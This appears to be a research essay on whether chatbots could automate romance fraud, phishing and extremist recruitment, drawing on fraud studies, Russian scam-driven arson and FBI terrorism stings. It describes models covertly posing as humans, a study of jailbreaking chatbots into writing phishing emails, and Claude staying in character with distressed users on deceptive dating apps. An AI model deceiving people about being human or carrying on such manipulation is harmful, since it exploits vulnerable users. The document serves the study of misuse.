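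## Romance fraud and phishing run with language models

Fraudsters already do much of what people fear from automated targeting. They approach strangers in large numbers and spend weeks winning the trust of those who answer. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which is based on complaints from the public, put losses from online crime at $20.9 billion, including $8.6 billion from investment fraud and $929 million from romance fraud. Many frauds combine the two, with the fraudster posing as a friend or lover before suggesting an investment.

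People who reported romance fraud had lost about $40,000 on average, and those who reported investment fraud about $118,500. Small losses probably go unreported more often than large ones, so a typical victim may lose much less. Even so, these averages are far above the $2,000 per success in the earlier cost estimates. Across all types of online crime, complainants aged 60 or over lost about $38,000 on average, compared with about $5,000 for those in their twenties. Older people usually have more savings to lose, so the difference doesn't show that they are easier to deceive.

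### The stages of a romance fraud and who does the work

Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, studied romance-baiting, in which a fraudster builds a relationship by text and then steers the target into a fake cryptocurrency investment. They divide it into three stages:

- **Hook.** Workers contact many strangers, for example with a text that seems to have gone to the wrong number. They drop people who seem unlikely to pay and move the rest to an encrypted messaging app.
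- **Line.** For weeks or months, workers send the target daily messages in the name of an invented person, who is usually attractive and well off. Investing comes up gradually, as something that has gone well for this person.
- **Sinker.** A senior specialist takes over and gets the target to put money into a fake trading platform. Early withdrawals often work, which encourages larger deposits. When the target later tries to take the money out, the platform demands fees or freezes the account.

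Between 2022 and 2025, Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in romance fraud, mostly in compounds in Southeast Asia. Of these, 115 were low-level workers, most of whom had survived trafficking, and 30 had more senior or specialised jobs, such as running compounds or laundering money. In one division in Myanmar, with about 300 staff, 87 per cent worked on the hook and line stages.

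The paper's abstract concludes from this that 87 per cent of scam labour is conversation that could readily be automated. That goes further than the evidence, which comes from a single division and is a count of employees, not hours. Those employees also spend some of their time setting up accounts or arranging the occasional video call. But the work does look easy to automate, because it is nearly all text and managers have already broken it down into scripts that a newcomer can follow. One former worker described copying and pasting the dialogue.

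From late 2024 the researchers also asked about AI, and all 34 people they interviewed in this period said workers used ChatGPT every day, mainly to translate messages, improve their style or draft replies from the chat history. Fewer than 35 per cent described more ambitious pilots, such as one worker using a model to keep up several conversations at once. Nobody described a model running the whole line stage by itself. The researchers found interviewees through charities, survivor networks and their own contacts, so these results can't be used to estimate how common ChatGPT use is across the industry.

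Insiders said cost was the main obstacle to full automation, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than access to a model. Cost is probably a smaller obstacle now, since a month of conversation with one of the cheapest models costs less than $2. Police raids are another reason to automate, because software doesn't require a compound full of captive workers.

Humans may keep running the sinker stage for longer. Insiders consistently said the gangs gave it only to senior staff, because a mistake in those few days could waste weeks of work. It also involves running the fake platform and laundering the money.

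### A week with a model and a human

Gressel and colleagues ran a week-long experiment over WhatsApp to test whether a model could handle the line stage on its own. They told participants that they would get to know two people online, but one of the two was a system built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with software that made its timing and typing look human. The person and the system both followed a seven-day plan adapted from fraudsters' playbooks but limited to friendship. On the last day, each asked the participant to install a harmless app. Of the 32 people who enrolled, 22 finished.

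Participants trusted the model more than the human overall (p < 0.01). The difference was clearest in emotional trust and was not statistically significant in perceived reliability. When the model asked participants to install the app, 46 per cent did, compared with 18 per cent when the human asked.

Those percentages amount to about ten people who complied with the model and four who complied with the human. Everyone received both requests, so the difference would be statistically significant at the usual threshold in an exact test only if all four who complied with the human had also complied with the model. The model recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle game, so some people may simply have preferred the productivity app.

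The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, who took part as part of their ordinary duties. The researchers acknowledge that the staff had neither the months of practice nor the desperation of workers in a scam compound. The experiment therefore suggests that a model can outdo a beginner, but not necessarily an experienced fraudster. The comparison is still useful because beginners do much of this work.

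Participants sent 70 to 80 per cent of their messages to the model. One called its company "almost addictive", and another praised it as a good listener. As in the contest with champion debaters, the model may have done better partly because it could put in more effort than a person. This is not a flaw in the experiment, because an operator would have the same advantage.

After the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one, compared with about 11 expected from guessing. The researchers attributed this to hindsight, since fraud victims also tend to recognise warning signs only afterwards. The result also means that the conversations contained clues people could use once they had a reason to look. Some participants became suspicious during the week, but nearly all of them accepted the model's excuses.

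The experiment provides little evidence about *r*, the share of strangers who reply and keep talking, because participants had agreed to chat with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day. They had also met these partners through a university, which gave them some reason to trust them. Installing an app in those circumstances is a much smaller step than sending savings to a stranger.

Gressel and colleagues also tested three commercial moderation tools on 250 invented romance-baiting conversations, each covering seven days. The tools flagged some, but always for the wrong reason, such as mistaking a friendly joke for harassment. One of the tools flagged 98 per cent of invented tax scams, which are full of threats and urgency. A filter that checks one message at a time would find few signs of fraud in weeks of friendly chat.

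### Phishing tests on older people

Phishing means sending messages that trick people into opening a link or giving away information. It needs much less trust than romance fraud, so phishing tests mainly provide evidence about first contact. For *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025), Heiding and Lermen worked with Reuters journalists to send chatbot-written emails to 108 older volunteers in California. Each person received one to three emails, 268 in all. Twelve people clicked on a link, equal to 11 per cent of the volunteers or 4.5 per cent of the number of emails.

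Heiding and Lermen call these twelve people "compromised", which is too strong, because they only opened a page that explained the study and did not hand over a password or any money. One email that drew clicks offered free coffee at a charity event. Some people who click on such an offer might well stop at a request for bank details, though others might not. One of the twelve, a retired doctor aged 85, had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank declined the transaction.

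According to Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam*, five of the nine emails tested drew clicks. Emails written by Meta's models drew eight clicks from 91 messages, while those written by ChatGPT and DeepSeek drew none from 73. These numbers are too small to rank the models, especially because the emails used different stories.

Heiding and Lermen point out that the volunteers may have been unusually careful because they knew they were in a study about emails and received several within a few days. Some also came from a computer club. But volunteers might also have opened an odd email because they assumed it was part of the study. The test didn't include human-written phishing emails or younger people for comparison, so it can't show that chatbots write better phishing emails than people do, or that older people are easier to fool.

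Heiding's earlier studies compared human and machine writers. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing*, GPT-4 wrote emails from a few details about each recipient, and the researchers compared them with emails that people had designed using an expert set of rules. About a year later, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) tested an AI tool that could also gather the information and send the emails without help. The study compared the fully automated tool with human experts, and with a version in which a person could improve the research or the wording.

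### What companies and police have found in the field

In 2025 the FBI received 22,364 complaints that it classed as AI-related, with losses of $893 million, or about 4 per cent of all reported losses. According to PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*, investment fraud accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses and romance fraud for only $19 million. That $19 million was about 2 per cent of all reported romance fraud losses.

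Those figures are a poor guide to how often scammers use chatbots. The FBI notes that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved, and a victim who believed a chatbot was a real partner would have no reason to mention AI. Other victims may mention AI because of a faked video, even though a person wrote every message. AI companies can see more of the conversations but usually can't see the payments.

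Most of the fraud that OpenAI has described involved people using ChatGPT as an assistant. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) reported on a network, apparently based in Cambodia, that used OpenAI's models to translate and write comments for romance-baiting. Later that year, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) noted that criminals were adding AI to their existing ways of working rather than designing new ones around it. *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 2026) described a similar pattern in another Cambodian network, which used ChatGPT to create personas, translate conversations and forge documents. The network also used ChatGPT to keep records of its workers' debts and fines, and some messages referred to detention and escape attempts.

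OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes "Date Bait", an operation in which a fake dating agency advertised to men in Indonesia. The adverts led to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which sent men on to the messaging app Telegram. There, automated software handled part of the conversation and human workers using ChatGPT handled the rest. A "mentor" then pressed the target to complete a series of tasks, each requiring a larger payment. OpenAI thought the network was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month, but it based this estimate on the scammers' own messages, which it could not verify.

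Date Bait closely resembles the arrangement Hall imagined for terrorist recruitment, in which chatbots talk to people first and pass the most likely recruits to humans. It also depended on targeted adverts, which OpenAI judged had done much to bring people in. OpenAI found that using AI to write the material was not in itself decisive in the operations it studied.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the clearest known case of models deceiving people without human help. A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps, mainly for Americans, and advertised them as fully human, but Claude ran about three-quarters of the profiles that users saw. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these personas talked to at least 25,000 people and produced about 2.36 million messages. The studio hired real people for the remaining profiles, partly because they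 could appear on live video when users wanted proof that the app was genuine.

Users paid to send more messages and see more matches, so the chatbots could bring in money by keeping them talking and never had to persuade anyone to make a large investment. Anthropic does not report how much users lost or how many of them paid, so the case shows that automated deception can reach many people, but not how well it works on each of them.

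In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, vulnerable users disclosed a serious illness or acute distress. The model's written reasoning identified the harm, but its replies stayed in character. The studio's instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion chatbot, and no single conversation revealed the charges or the false advertising.

Anthropic presents its cases as the most notable ones it found rather than as typical misuse, so they can't show what share of fraud is automated. Companies also can't monitor open-weight models that criminals run on their own computers, so a gang that used one to automate its conversations could operate for a long time before any company or researcher described it.

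### Fraud that ends in arson

Besides taking their money, some fraudsters have talked victims in Russia into committing arson. Mediazona's *The police are already looking for you. I’m a scammer* (2025) counted 187 attacks that phone scammers had organised since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, mostly against military enlistment offices, banks and police cars. There were six in 2022, 89 in 2023 and 92 in 2024. Meduza's *Police blame Ukrainian scammers for wave of arson attacks and explosions* (2024) cites Mediazona's count of 34 arson attacks in ten days in December 2024.

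The callers were human, and Mediazona does not describe any use of AI. They typically posed as bank staff or security officers and persuaded targets to move their savings to a "safe" account. Once the money was gone, they told the targets that carrying out an attack would help catch the thieves and recover it. They also frightened them and forbade them to talk to relatives.

Galina Ivanova, a pensioner in St Petersburg, received hundreds of calls in a month and lost up to 500,000 roubles (about €4,900), according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *St. Petersburg pensioner jailed for 10 years for military recruitment office arson* (2025). She then briefly set a minivan on fire while on the phone to someone she believed was an agent of the FSB, Russia's security service. A court sentenced her to ten years in prison.

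None of the scam victims whose criminal convictions Mediazona examined had a clear anti-war position, and character references often described them as patriots who supported the president. The callers had misled them about the facts so that an attack on the state looked like a way of helping it, which is not radicalisation in any ordinary sense.

Mediazona found 24 verdicts with detailed testimony. The stories are so alike that widespread invention seems unlikely, although defendants have a motive to say that someone deceived them and the authorities may like to blame Ukrainians. Nobody knows how many people the scammers called. Mediazona notes that most victims stop talking to the callers once their money is gone, so arsonists were probably a small minority even of those who had paid.

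Most of the attacks also targeted property. Of the 132 cases in which Mediazona knew the charges, two were for attempted murder. One convicted pensioner, Zhumagul Kurbanova, told the court that she hadn't wanted to hurt or kill anyone and had wanted the scammers to go to jail. Someone who would burn a door because they believe they are helping the police might still refuse to stab a stranger, even if the caller is convincing.

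### What fraud predicts about radicalisation

Fraud is good evidence that an invented person can keep a stranger talking for weeks, and increasingly good evidence that a model can handle most of the conversation. A recruiter posing as a friend would rely on the same patience and flattery, and would also want to keep the target's relatives from finding out. Fraud is therefore a fairly good guide to *r*, although people who have installed a dating app, unlike most people, are hoping for messages from strangers.

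Fraud is a much poorer guide to *b* and *a*, the share of targets whose beliefs change and the share who then act. A target can believe in a loving partner and a sound investment without changing their values, and most would like both to be real. Fraud victims also expect to end up richer, whereas a recruit to an extremist movement usually has to accept that violence is justified and then risk prison or death for it. The share of people who pay a fraudster is therefore not a sound estimate of the share who would attack somebody.

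Fraudsters get much quicker feedback than recruiters, which helps them improve. The Date Bait network produced daily reports on how much it might still take from each victim.

Romance-baiting gangs still pass their best prospects to experienced people, and an extremist group would have at least as much reason to do so. That would limit the benefit of cheap chatbots. If a group's chatbots talked to 50,000 people and 1 per cent seemed ready to go further, somebody would still have to deal with 500 strangers, any of whom might be an informant. A fraud gang can hire more people to do this, but a clandestine group would struggle to find many it could trust.

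The Russian attacks suggest a way around some of these difficulties. An operator who wants violence may not need to convert anybody if a false story can make the violence look lawful or necessary. The operator can also easily check the result. Ekaterina Babaeva live-streamed to the callers while her 17-year-old son threw a petrol bomb at an enlistment office, so they knew at once that the story had worked.

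It is uncertain whether chatbots could do this as well as people on the phone. The callers combined live conversation with fear and urgency, which is very different from months of friendly text. Public warnings seem to offer limited protection, even though the story changes little from one case to the next. At least 37 such attacks took place in six days in the summer of 2023, with footage all over social media, and an even larger wave followed in December 2024.

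## What terrorism stings show about inducing vulnerable people

In a sting, an informant or undercover officer gives a suspect the chance to commit a crime under police control. Police informants in the United States have spent months drawing people into attacks that could never have worked, whereas the callers who talked Russians into arson wanted real fires.

People who go along with a terrorism sting generally believe the attack is real, so stings provide better evidence about *a*, the share of persuaded people who go on to act, than any survey experiment does. But police don't choose their targets at random, and the public mostly hears about those who agreed to take part.

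In a typical sting, an informant poses as a member of a terrorist group, gets to know the suspect and records their conversations. If the suspect talks about violence, the informant offers help, such as money, a plan or weapons. The suspect then takes a step towards an attack, often with a fake bomb, and police arrest them.

Terrorism stings became much more common after the attacks of 11 September 2001. *Explaining the Emergence of Entrapment in Post-9/11 Terrorism Investigations* (Norris, 2019) draws on interviews with 37 people who knew the cases well, including lawyers, former FBI agents and suspects. From 1976 until 2001, the FBI's rules barred informants from encouraging suspects to commit crimes. Afterwards the bureau loosened the rules and recruited thousands of informants in Muslim communities, paying some more than $200,000 and offering others leniency over criminal or immigration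 charges. Informants who report no threat are unlikely to earn these rewards, so some target whoever is easiest to manipulate.

### Inducement, predisposition and entrapment

Inducement means government agents persuaded or pressed somebody to commit a crime, which goes further than giving them the opportunity. Predisposition is a person's readiness to commit that kind of crime before the agents approached them. Entrapment is the inducement of somebody who was not predisposed, and an entrapped defendant should go free.

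The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *United States of America v. Cromitie (Williams)* (2013) explains how this works at a trial. The defendant first has to show inducement. The prosecution must then prove predisposition beyond reasonable doubt, which it can do in any of three ways:

- the defendant had already been committing similar crimes
- the defendant had already formed a "design" to commit such a crime
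- the defendant agreed readily when the agents proposed it.

The judges admitted that a defendant's ready agreement is hard to interpret, because it can come from someone who has wanted to commit the crime for years or from someone who had never thought of it before being asked. They suggested that juries may really be deciding whether the defendant would probably have agreed if someone other than a government agent had asked.

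In 1994 the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court in Chicago, made a version of that question part of the law. It ruled six to five that defendants must also have been in a position where some criminal would probably have drawn them into the crime if the government had not. A drug addict might be in a position to sell drugs, but few people are in a position to fire a missile. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, rejected this requirement because it thought people willing to commit terrorism should not go free just because they had no way of getting a missile.

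Defendants can also argue that the government's conduct was too outrageous for a conviction to stand, but this almost never works. Courts generally look for coercion or physical abuse, and they allow feigned friendship, cash and coaching in how to commit the crime. The law therefore permits most of the methods that would interest an operator, and an informant's persuasion may have made a difference even when an entrapment defence fails.

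### The Newburgh case

Shahed Hussain, a Pakistani immigrant with a conviction for fraud, first cooperated with investigators to avoid deportation and later became a paid FBI informant. In 2008 the FBI had him attend a mosque in Newburgh, a town north of New York City with a high poverty rate. He posed as a wealthy businessman, and the FBI provided a house with hidden recording equipment.

James Cromitie walked up to Hussain in the mosque's car park that June. Cromitie was 42, earned less than $14,000 a year on the night shift at Walmart and had several convictions for petty drug offences. According to Hussain, Cromitie said in this first conversation, which nobody recorded, that he wanted to die like a martyr and to "do something to America".

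On the FBI's instructions, Hussain then claimed to represent Jaish-e-Mohammed, a Pakistani terrorist group, and Cromitie said he wanted to join. Over the following months, Hussain recorded him talking about attacking a bridge, a synagogue and a police car. Cromitie also boasted that he had bombed a police station and stolen guns from Walmart. In a later ruling, *United States v. Williams* (McMahon, 2023), the trial judge described Cromitie as a small-time grifter with no history of violence who was only pretending to be a terrorist.

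For months Cromitie did almost nothing about any of it. While Hussain spent two months in Pakistan, Cromitie "just dropped everything", as he later admitted. Hussain bought him a camera and took him to photograph military planes at Stewart Airport, but Cromitie sold the camera to a neighbour. He then said he was going to North Carolina, and Hussain could not reach him for six weeks.

In April 2009 Cromitie, who had lost his job, phoned Hussain to say he needed money. Hussain replied that he had already told Cromitie he could make him $250,000, and Cromitie asked to meet. During the operation Hussain also offered him a barber's shop worth $70,000, a BMW and a family holiday in Puerto Rico.

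By the end of the month David Williams, Onta Williams and Laguerre Payen had joined as lookouts after each was offered $5,000. Hussain showed members of the group how to use fake bombs and missiles supplied by the FBI. On 20 May he drove all four men to the Bronx, where Cromitie left the bombs in cars outside two synagogues and FBI agents arrested them. The plan had been to fire missiles at the planes afterwards.

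A jury deliberated for eight days before convicting all four. Each received 25 years, the minimum that the law allowed for the missile charges.

### Why the judges disagreed

All three appeal judges agreed that Hussain had induced Cromitie, and that the three lookouts had not been entrapped, because they had joined so readily. The judges disagreed about whether Cromitie was predisposed to commit the crime.

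The two judges in the majority thought that, for terrorism, a general intention to harm US interests was enough to count as a "design". They inferred this intention from what Cromitie said at the first meeting, which they interpreted in light of his later remarks. In one recording he told Hussain that he had raised the subject himself when they met. In another he said that God had given him his own will, so nobody could blame Hussain for enticing him.

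In his partial dissent in *United States of America v. Cromitie (Williams)*, Chief Judge Jacobs (2013) called these statements wishes rather than a design. Most of the detailed talk came after months of encouragement, so it was evidence that the inducement had worked and revealed little about Cromitie's earlier state of mind. Jacobs also thought Cromitie was incompetent, because he could not assemble the bombs without help or open the boot of the car, and he forgot to switch one bomb on. In Jacobs's view, feelings of grievance are common and "in most people will never combust".

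The disagreement matters less for estimating what persuasion can do than it did for Cromitie. Even the majority accepted that he would not have planned and carried out an elaborate bombing on his own, yet he took part in what he thought was a real attack.

It is harder to tell what brought Cromitie to that point. Ten months of friendship and religious argument produced plenty of violent talk, but he committed himself only when he was broke. Hussain's reply on the phone implies that he had mentioned the $250,000 before and Cromitie had not taken it up, so Cromitie's need for money had probably changed rather than the offer. Cromitie's vulnerability was partly temporary, and Hussain benefited from still being in touch, or at least reachable, when it got worse.

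The lookouts agreed within days, for far smaller sums and mainly because people they knew asked them. They expressed enthusiasm for the cause once they were involved, but nobody had spent months converting them.

### The releases

McMahon had always thought the sentences unjust. In July 2023 she ordered the release of the three lookouts, writing that "the real lead conspirator was the United States". She concluded that the FBI had added the missiles to the plot to make sure the men would receive at least 25 years.

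Six months later, McMahon ordered Cromitie's release after 15 years in prison (*United States of America v. James Cromitie*, 2024). Prosecutors had argued that he deserved to serve longer than the others because he had recruited them and made antisemitic remarks. McMahon answered that Hussain had pressed Cromitie to find recruits, started the antisemitic conversations and encouraged him to respond in kind.

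Both orders granted compassionate release, which in American law shortens a sentence for extraordinary reasons but leaves the conviction in place. The Constitutional Accountability Center, a legal organisation that filed a brief in the case, reports that the Supreme Court ruled in May 2026 that doubts about the validity of a conviction do not justify this kind of release. Defendants who think an informant entrapped them will now find it harder to get compassionate release unless they have another argument, such as the length of their sentences, which the Newburgh defendants cited.

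Newburgh is a risky case to generalise from. McMahon wrote in 2024 that the government had never treated anybody else as it treated Cromitie, and she had said earlier that she knew of no other case in which agents had used so many tactics on one person.

### Shahawar Matin Siraj

The case of Shahawar Matin Siraj had less to do with money. Siraj, a Pakistani immigrant, worked in his uncle's Islamic bookshop in Brooklyn. Over several months in 2004, Osama Eldawoody, a New York police informant, recorded him discussing a plan to bomb the Herald Square subway station.

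Siraj was already angry about American soldiers' abuse of Muslim prisoners. His lawyers argued that Eldawoody, who was paid about $100,000, had stirred up this hatred. Prosecutors pointed to recordings in which Siraj sounded proud of the plot and to hostile remarks he had made before it began. Police records reportedly described him as extremely impressionable because of severe intellectual limitations. When Eldawoody asked him to take part in the attack, he said he would have to ask his mother. He had no explosives and did not know how to make any.

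A jury convicted him of conspiracy in 2006, and he received 30 years. The Intercept (2024) reported that he was seeking early release and had written that he was "ultimately responsible" for his actions. This is weak evidence of how far Eldawoody influenced him, since a prisoner asking a judge for mercy has good reason to accept responsibility.

Siraj's case is closer than Cromitie's to what a chatbot could do, because an informant worked on an existing grievance mostly by talking. But Cromitie placed what he believed were bombs, whereas Siraj never got beyond a plan that he was hesitant to join. Siraj was convicted of conspiracy, which does not require a working bomb, so his conviction is poor evidence that he would have carried one into a station.

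### How often informants did the pushing

In *Estimating the Prevalence of Entrapment in Post-9/11 Terrorism Cases* (2015), Jesse Norris and Hanna Grol-Prokopczyk looked for signs of entrapment in all terrorism cases that involved an informant or undercover agent in the thirteen years after the 2001 attacks. According to Norris's later summary, these cases had about 300 defendants, and about 30 per cent of the cases had numerous indicators of entrapment. Many defendants had expressed no support for terrorism before the operation, or had sympathised with it without planning to do anything.

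In some cases informants tried to radicalise defendants, pressed them repeatedly or offered them hundreds of thousands of dollars. The other roughly 70 per cent of cases had fewer indicators or none, which suggests that many defendants needed little persuading. But the records may not show all the pressure informants applied, particularly when a defendant pleaded guilty instead of going to trial.

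Norris accepts that a few stings may have prevented attacks by infiltrating terrorist conspiracies. Nobody can observe what the other defendants would have done if left alone, so any count of prevented attacks is partly a matter of opinion.

Human Rights Watch found in *Illusion of Justice* (2014) that investigators had often targeted people who had mental illnesses or intellectual disabilities, or who were very poor. Norris describes many defendants as severely mentally ill, or so inept that they could hardly have attacked anyone on their own. These findings don't show how much more likely such people are than others to give in. If informants mostly approached poor and mentally ill people, most of those who agreed would be poor or mentally ill, even if everyone else was just as easy to persuade.

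The number of people drawn in also depends on how hard the government tries. Norris cites earlier research that found more stings after the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, when right-wing extremists were the main concern, but no increase in strong entrapment claims. After 2001, both stings and strong entrapment claims increased. Defendants in right-wing cases also made such claims less often than Muslim defendants, and the abuses they alleged were less serious. The FBI's rules and priorities had changed, and American Muslims are unlikely to have suddenly become easier to persuade.

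### The government's reply

A conviction doesn't show that the defendant would have acted without the informant, because the jury decides whether he was guilty under the law. Officials often point out that juries heard about the informants' behaviour and still convicted in nearly every case. By Norris's account, the entrapment defence has influenced only a few acquittals. Norris adds that jurors and judges may reason in a circle, treating the fact that someone gave in as proof that he was predisposed. One lawyer recalled an FBI agent saying of a defendant who had held no pro-terrorist views that "we gave him a test and he failed".

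The government also stresses that many targets had voiced violent wishes. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit thought the FBI would have neglected its duty if it had heard Cromitie's remarks and not tested how far he would go. That is a good argument for investigating him, but a less convincing one for offering him $250,000 when he kept disappearing, since many people with no interest in terrorism might do something terrible for that much money.

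Finally, a real recruiter might have found these people first. The majority in Cromitie's appeal thought that al-Qaeda's potential recruits seldom have a specific attack in mind, but wish to harm the United States and would listen to somebody with a plan, whether persuading them took a week or several months. On this view, the worshippers at the two synagogues were lucky that the first person to approach Cromitie with a plan was working for the FBI. Prosecutors went further at sentencing, arguing that the men were dangerous because they were willing to submit to someone they believed was a terrorist, whether or not a real recruiter would ever have approached them.

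Norris replies that he knows of no case in which a terrorist group picked out a reluctant and inept person and kept raising its offer. If only the FBI does this, we learn very little about the danger a person poses in ordinary life from the fact that they gave in to an FBI informant. Norris is a severe critic of the stings, which he calls a form of state crime, but a single good counterexample could refute his claim about terrorist recruiters.

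### From informants to chatbots

Norris's reply depends on what recruiters have been willing to do, and cheap chatbots could change that. A terrorist group has at least two good reasons to avoid a man like Cromitie. He would take up months of a recruiter's time, and he would probably bungle the attack. When a month of automated conversation costs a few dollars, the first reason largely disappears. An operator could stay in touch with thousands of reluctant people and wait for some of them to lose a job or go through a divorce.

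A patient recruiter like the one prosecutors imagined might then exist. More people would be in the position the Seventh Circuit described, where a criminal would probably have approached them if the government had not. Someone Norris would rightly have called harmless in 2009 could become more dangerous without changing, because public safety had depended partly on nobody bothering to recruit him.

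However, besides talking to the men, Hussain brought the weapons, proposed much of the plan and drove them to the target, which they had no other way to reach. A chatbot could help with a plan, but someone like Cromitie would have to get explosives and build a bomb alone, and he could barely manage a fake one with an instructor beside him. Stings therefore tend to exaggerate how many people a chatbot could lead into a bombing. They are a better guide to cruder attacks that need little skill or equipment, such as the fires that the Russian callers talked pensioners into starting.

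Hussain only offered Cromitie the $250,000, and a chatbot can make the same offer for free, which makes money less of an obstacle to copying the sting. But Cromitie had more reason to believe the offer than most strangers on the internet would, since he had spent months with a man who seemed rich. An operator could build trust with small payments, as fraudsters do when they let victims withdraw their first profits, but paying a future attacker would leave a trail for the police.

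Hussain also gave Cromitie company. Cromitie often told Hussain that he loved him, and Hussain often said it back. Research on companion chatbots suggests that text alone can produce some of this attachment. But a nervous recruit is most likely to change his mind on the day of the attack, and Hussain was there in person that day, whereas a man alone at home with a chatbot can close the app.

Cromitie's behaviour also shows that transcripts can mislead. For months he said the kind of things a recruiter would want to hear, but whenever Hussain went away he did nothing. An operator who judged success by what targets wrote would count many such people as converts. Researchers who treat violent statements to a chatbot as a sign that someone is close to violence make the same mistake.

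The most serious gap in the evidence is that nobody counts the targets who refused. Even if an informant had persuaded every one of the roughly 300 defendants in Norris and Grol-Prokopczyk's study to commit a crime, the success rate would depend on how many people informants had approached. It would be about one in ten if they had approached 3,000 people, and about one in 1,000 if they had approached 300,000. Court records are consistent with either figure, and informants did not choose the people they approached at random. Stings show that some people who would not have acted alone will attempt an attack if another person makes it easy enough, but we can't use them to estimate *a*.

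### Automated undercover agents

Some American police forces have begun to automate the informant's side of the conversation. According to 404 Media's *This ‘College Protester’ Isn’t Real. It’s an AI-Powered Undercover Bot for Cops* (2025), departments near the Mexican border were paying hundreds of thousands of dollars for Overwatch, made by the New York company Massive Blue. Overwatch creates AI personas that collect intelligence on people by talking to them over text messages and social media. Its intended targets included suspected drug and human traffickers, as well as "college protesters" and "radicalized" political activists.

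By the summer of 2024, Overwatch had not led to any known arrests. This is a reason to doubt the company's claims for its product, but only weak evidence about whether chatbots can induce crimes. The personas were mainly meant to gather information, and the number of arrests doesn't show how many people they talked to or whether they ever proposed anything illegal.

If police did use such personas for stings, they could, like any other operator, target far more people than human informants can. Hussain spent most of a year on Cromitie, and the effort involved limits how many people the FBI can test more than the law or the bureau's own rules do. The Brennan Center (2023), a legal research institute that wants the rules reformed, noted that the rules that had allowed the Newburgh operation were still in force that October. If automated personas tested 100,000 people and talked 1 per cent of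 them into agreeing to a crime, police could arrest 1,000 people, even if no real recruiter would ever have contacted any of them.

Automated stings would have one advantage for courts and researchers, which is that software can save every message. The judges in Cromitie's appeal had to rely on Hussain's account of the crucial first conversation, although McMahon found that he had lied even at the trial. A full set of logs would show who first mentioned violence, and would also cover the people who said no. Police seem unlikely to release such logs, since 404 Media had to file dozens of public records requests for its reporting on Overwatch.

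## How online recruitment leads to violence, and how rarely

Stings don't show how often approval of violence leads people to commit it. Terrorism researchers have studied this question by comparing how many people say violence is justified with how many commit it, and have found that far fewer commit it.

### Why opinion and action need separate models

After the 11 September 2001 attacks, several researchers described the path to terrorism as a sequence of stages. Fathali Moghaddam's 2005 "staircase" had six floors, from a sense of injustice at the bottom to treating enemy civilians as legitimate targets at the top. Two New York police analysts proposed a four-stage version in 2007. McCauley and Moskalenko (2017), in *Understanding Political Radicalization*, point out that both models leave the step from believing in violence to committing it largely unexplained. Critics call the underlying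 idea a conveyor belt because it implies that extremist ideas lead people to violence more or less automatically.

McCauley and Moskalenko, psychologists at Bryn Mawr College, replaced the single sequence with two pyramids. Each is widest at the bottom because most people are there.

| Level | Opinion pyramid | Action pyramid |
|---|---|---|
| Top | Feel a personal moral duty to use violence | Commit illegal acts against civilians |
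| Third | Think violence for the cause is justified | Break the law for the cause |
| Second | Support the cause but not violence | Campaign legally |
| Base | Do not care about the cause | Do nothing |

Everyone has a place on both pyramids, and a person can move up one without moving up the other. People can also skip levels or come back down. A chatbot that persuades someone moves them up the opinion pyramid, which affects *b*, the share of targets whose beliefs change enough. Whether anyone gets hurt depends on movement up the action pyramid, which affects *a*, the share of those people who then act.

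In polls, at least 5 per cent of Muslims in the United States and Britain said that suicide bombing of civilians in defence of Islam was often or sometimes justified. That is about 50,000 adults in each country. Perhaps only hundreds took any part in jihadist violence. McCauley and Moskalenko conclude that 99 per cent of people with radical ideas never act on them.

Other researchers often repeat this figure, but it is only a rough ratio, because some people may answer a survey question about suicide bombing without much thought and "hundreds" is not an exact count over a fixed period. Still, even a large error would not close the gap. Suicide and murder show similar gaps between thought and action. About 45 per cent of college students report having had suicidal thoughts, while 5 per cent ever attempt suicide, and in one survey as many as 91 per cent had thought about killing somebody.

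People also act without holding radical ideas. Some want revenge or status, and others follow a friend or relative who is already involved. The psychiatrist Marc Sageman, who studied jihadist networks, gave examples of recruits who adopted the ideology only after joining a group through people they knew. Most foreign fighters who went to Iraq travelled in small groups, and a chatbot that imitates a friend can't travel with a recruit.

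Opportunity may matter as much as motive. Humam al-Balawi, a Jordanian, published fierce jihadist writing online for months but did nothing more until Jordanian intelligence sent him to Pakistan. He then carried out a suicide bombing at a CIA base in Afghanistan. His posts expressed the same extreme opinions before and after he had the means to act on them.

A British study compared 58 terrorists inspired by al-Qaeda with 28 Muslims who held radical views but were not violent. Both groups felt excluded and distrusted the government. The non-violent radicals were more likely to have been to university, to have a job and to have joined political protests. Peer pressure was common among the terrorists, as was a culture in which violence brought status. The samples were small, but they suggest that the strength of people's grievances is often not what separates the two groups.

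The pyramids describe where people are but do not explain why some of them move. They are still useful in practice because they show that preventing violence need not depend on changing minds. *The ABC Model* (McCauley, 2020) suggests that efforts to stop people acting might even work better without attempts to change their opinions.

### Which characteristics go with violence

*Cognitive and behavioral radicalization* (Wolfowicz, Litmanovitz and colleagues, 2021) pooled 127 studies from democratic countries to find which characteristics are associated with radical attitudes, intentions and behaviour. Most of the studies measured only attitudes or intentions. Twelve compared terrorists with the general population or with non-violent radicals, and several others asked people about their own political violence.

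The table gives some of the correlations with radical behaviour, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

| Characteristic | Correlation | Estimates pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier imprisonment | 0.63 | 2 |
| Being male | 0.39 | 7 |
| Recent job loss | 0.37 | 2 |
| Criminal record | 0.35 | 4 |
| Contact with extremists online | 0.31 | 2 |
| Radical attitudes | 0.30 | 11 |
| Friends involved in crime or extremism | 0.30 | 4 |
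| Unemployment | 0.19 | 7 |
| Mental health problems | 0.16 | 2 |

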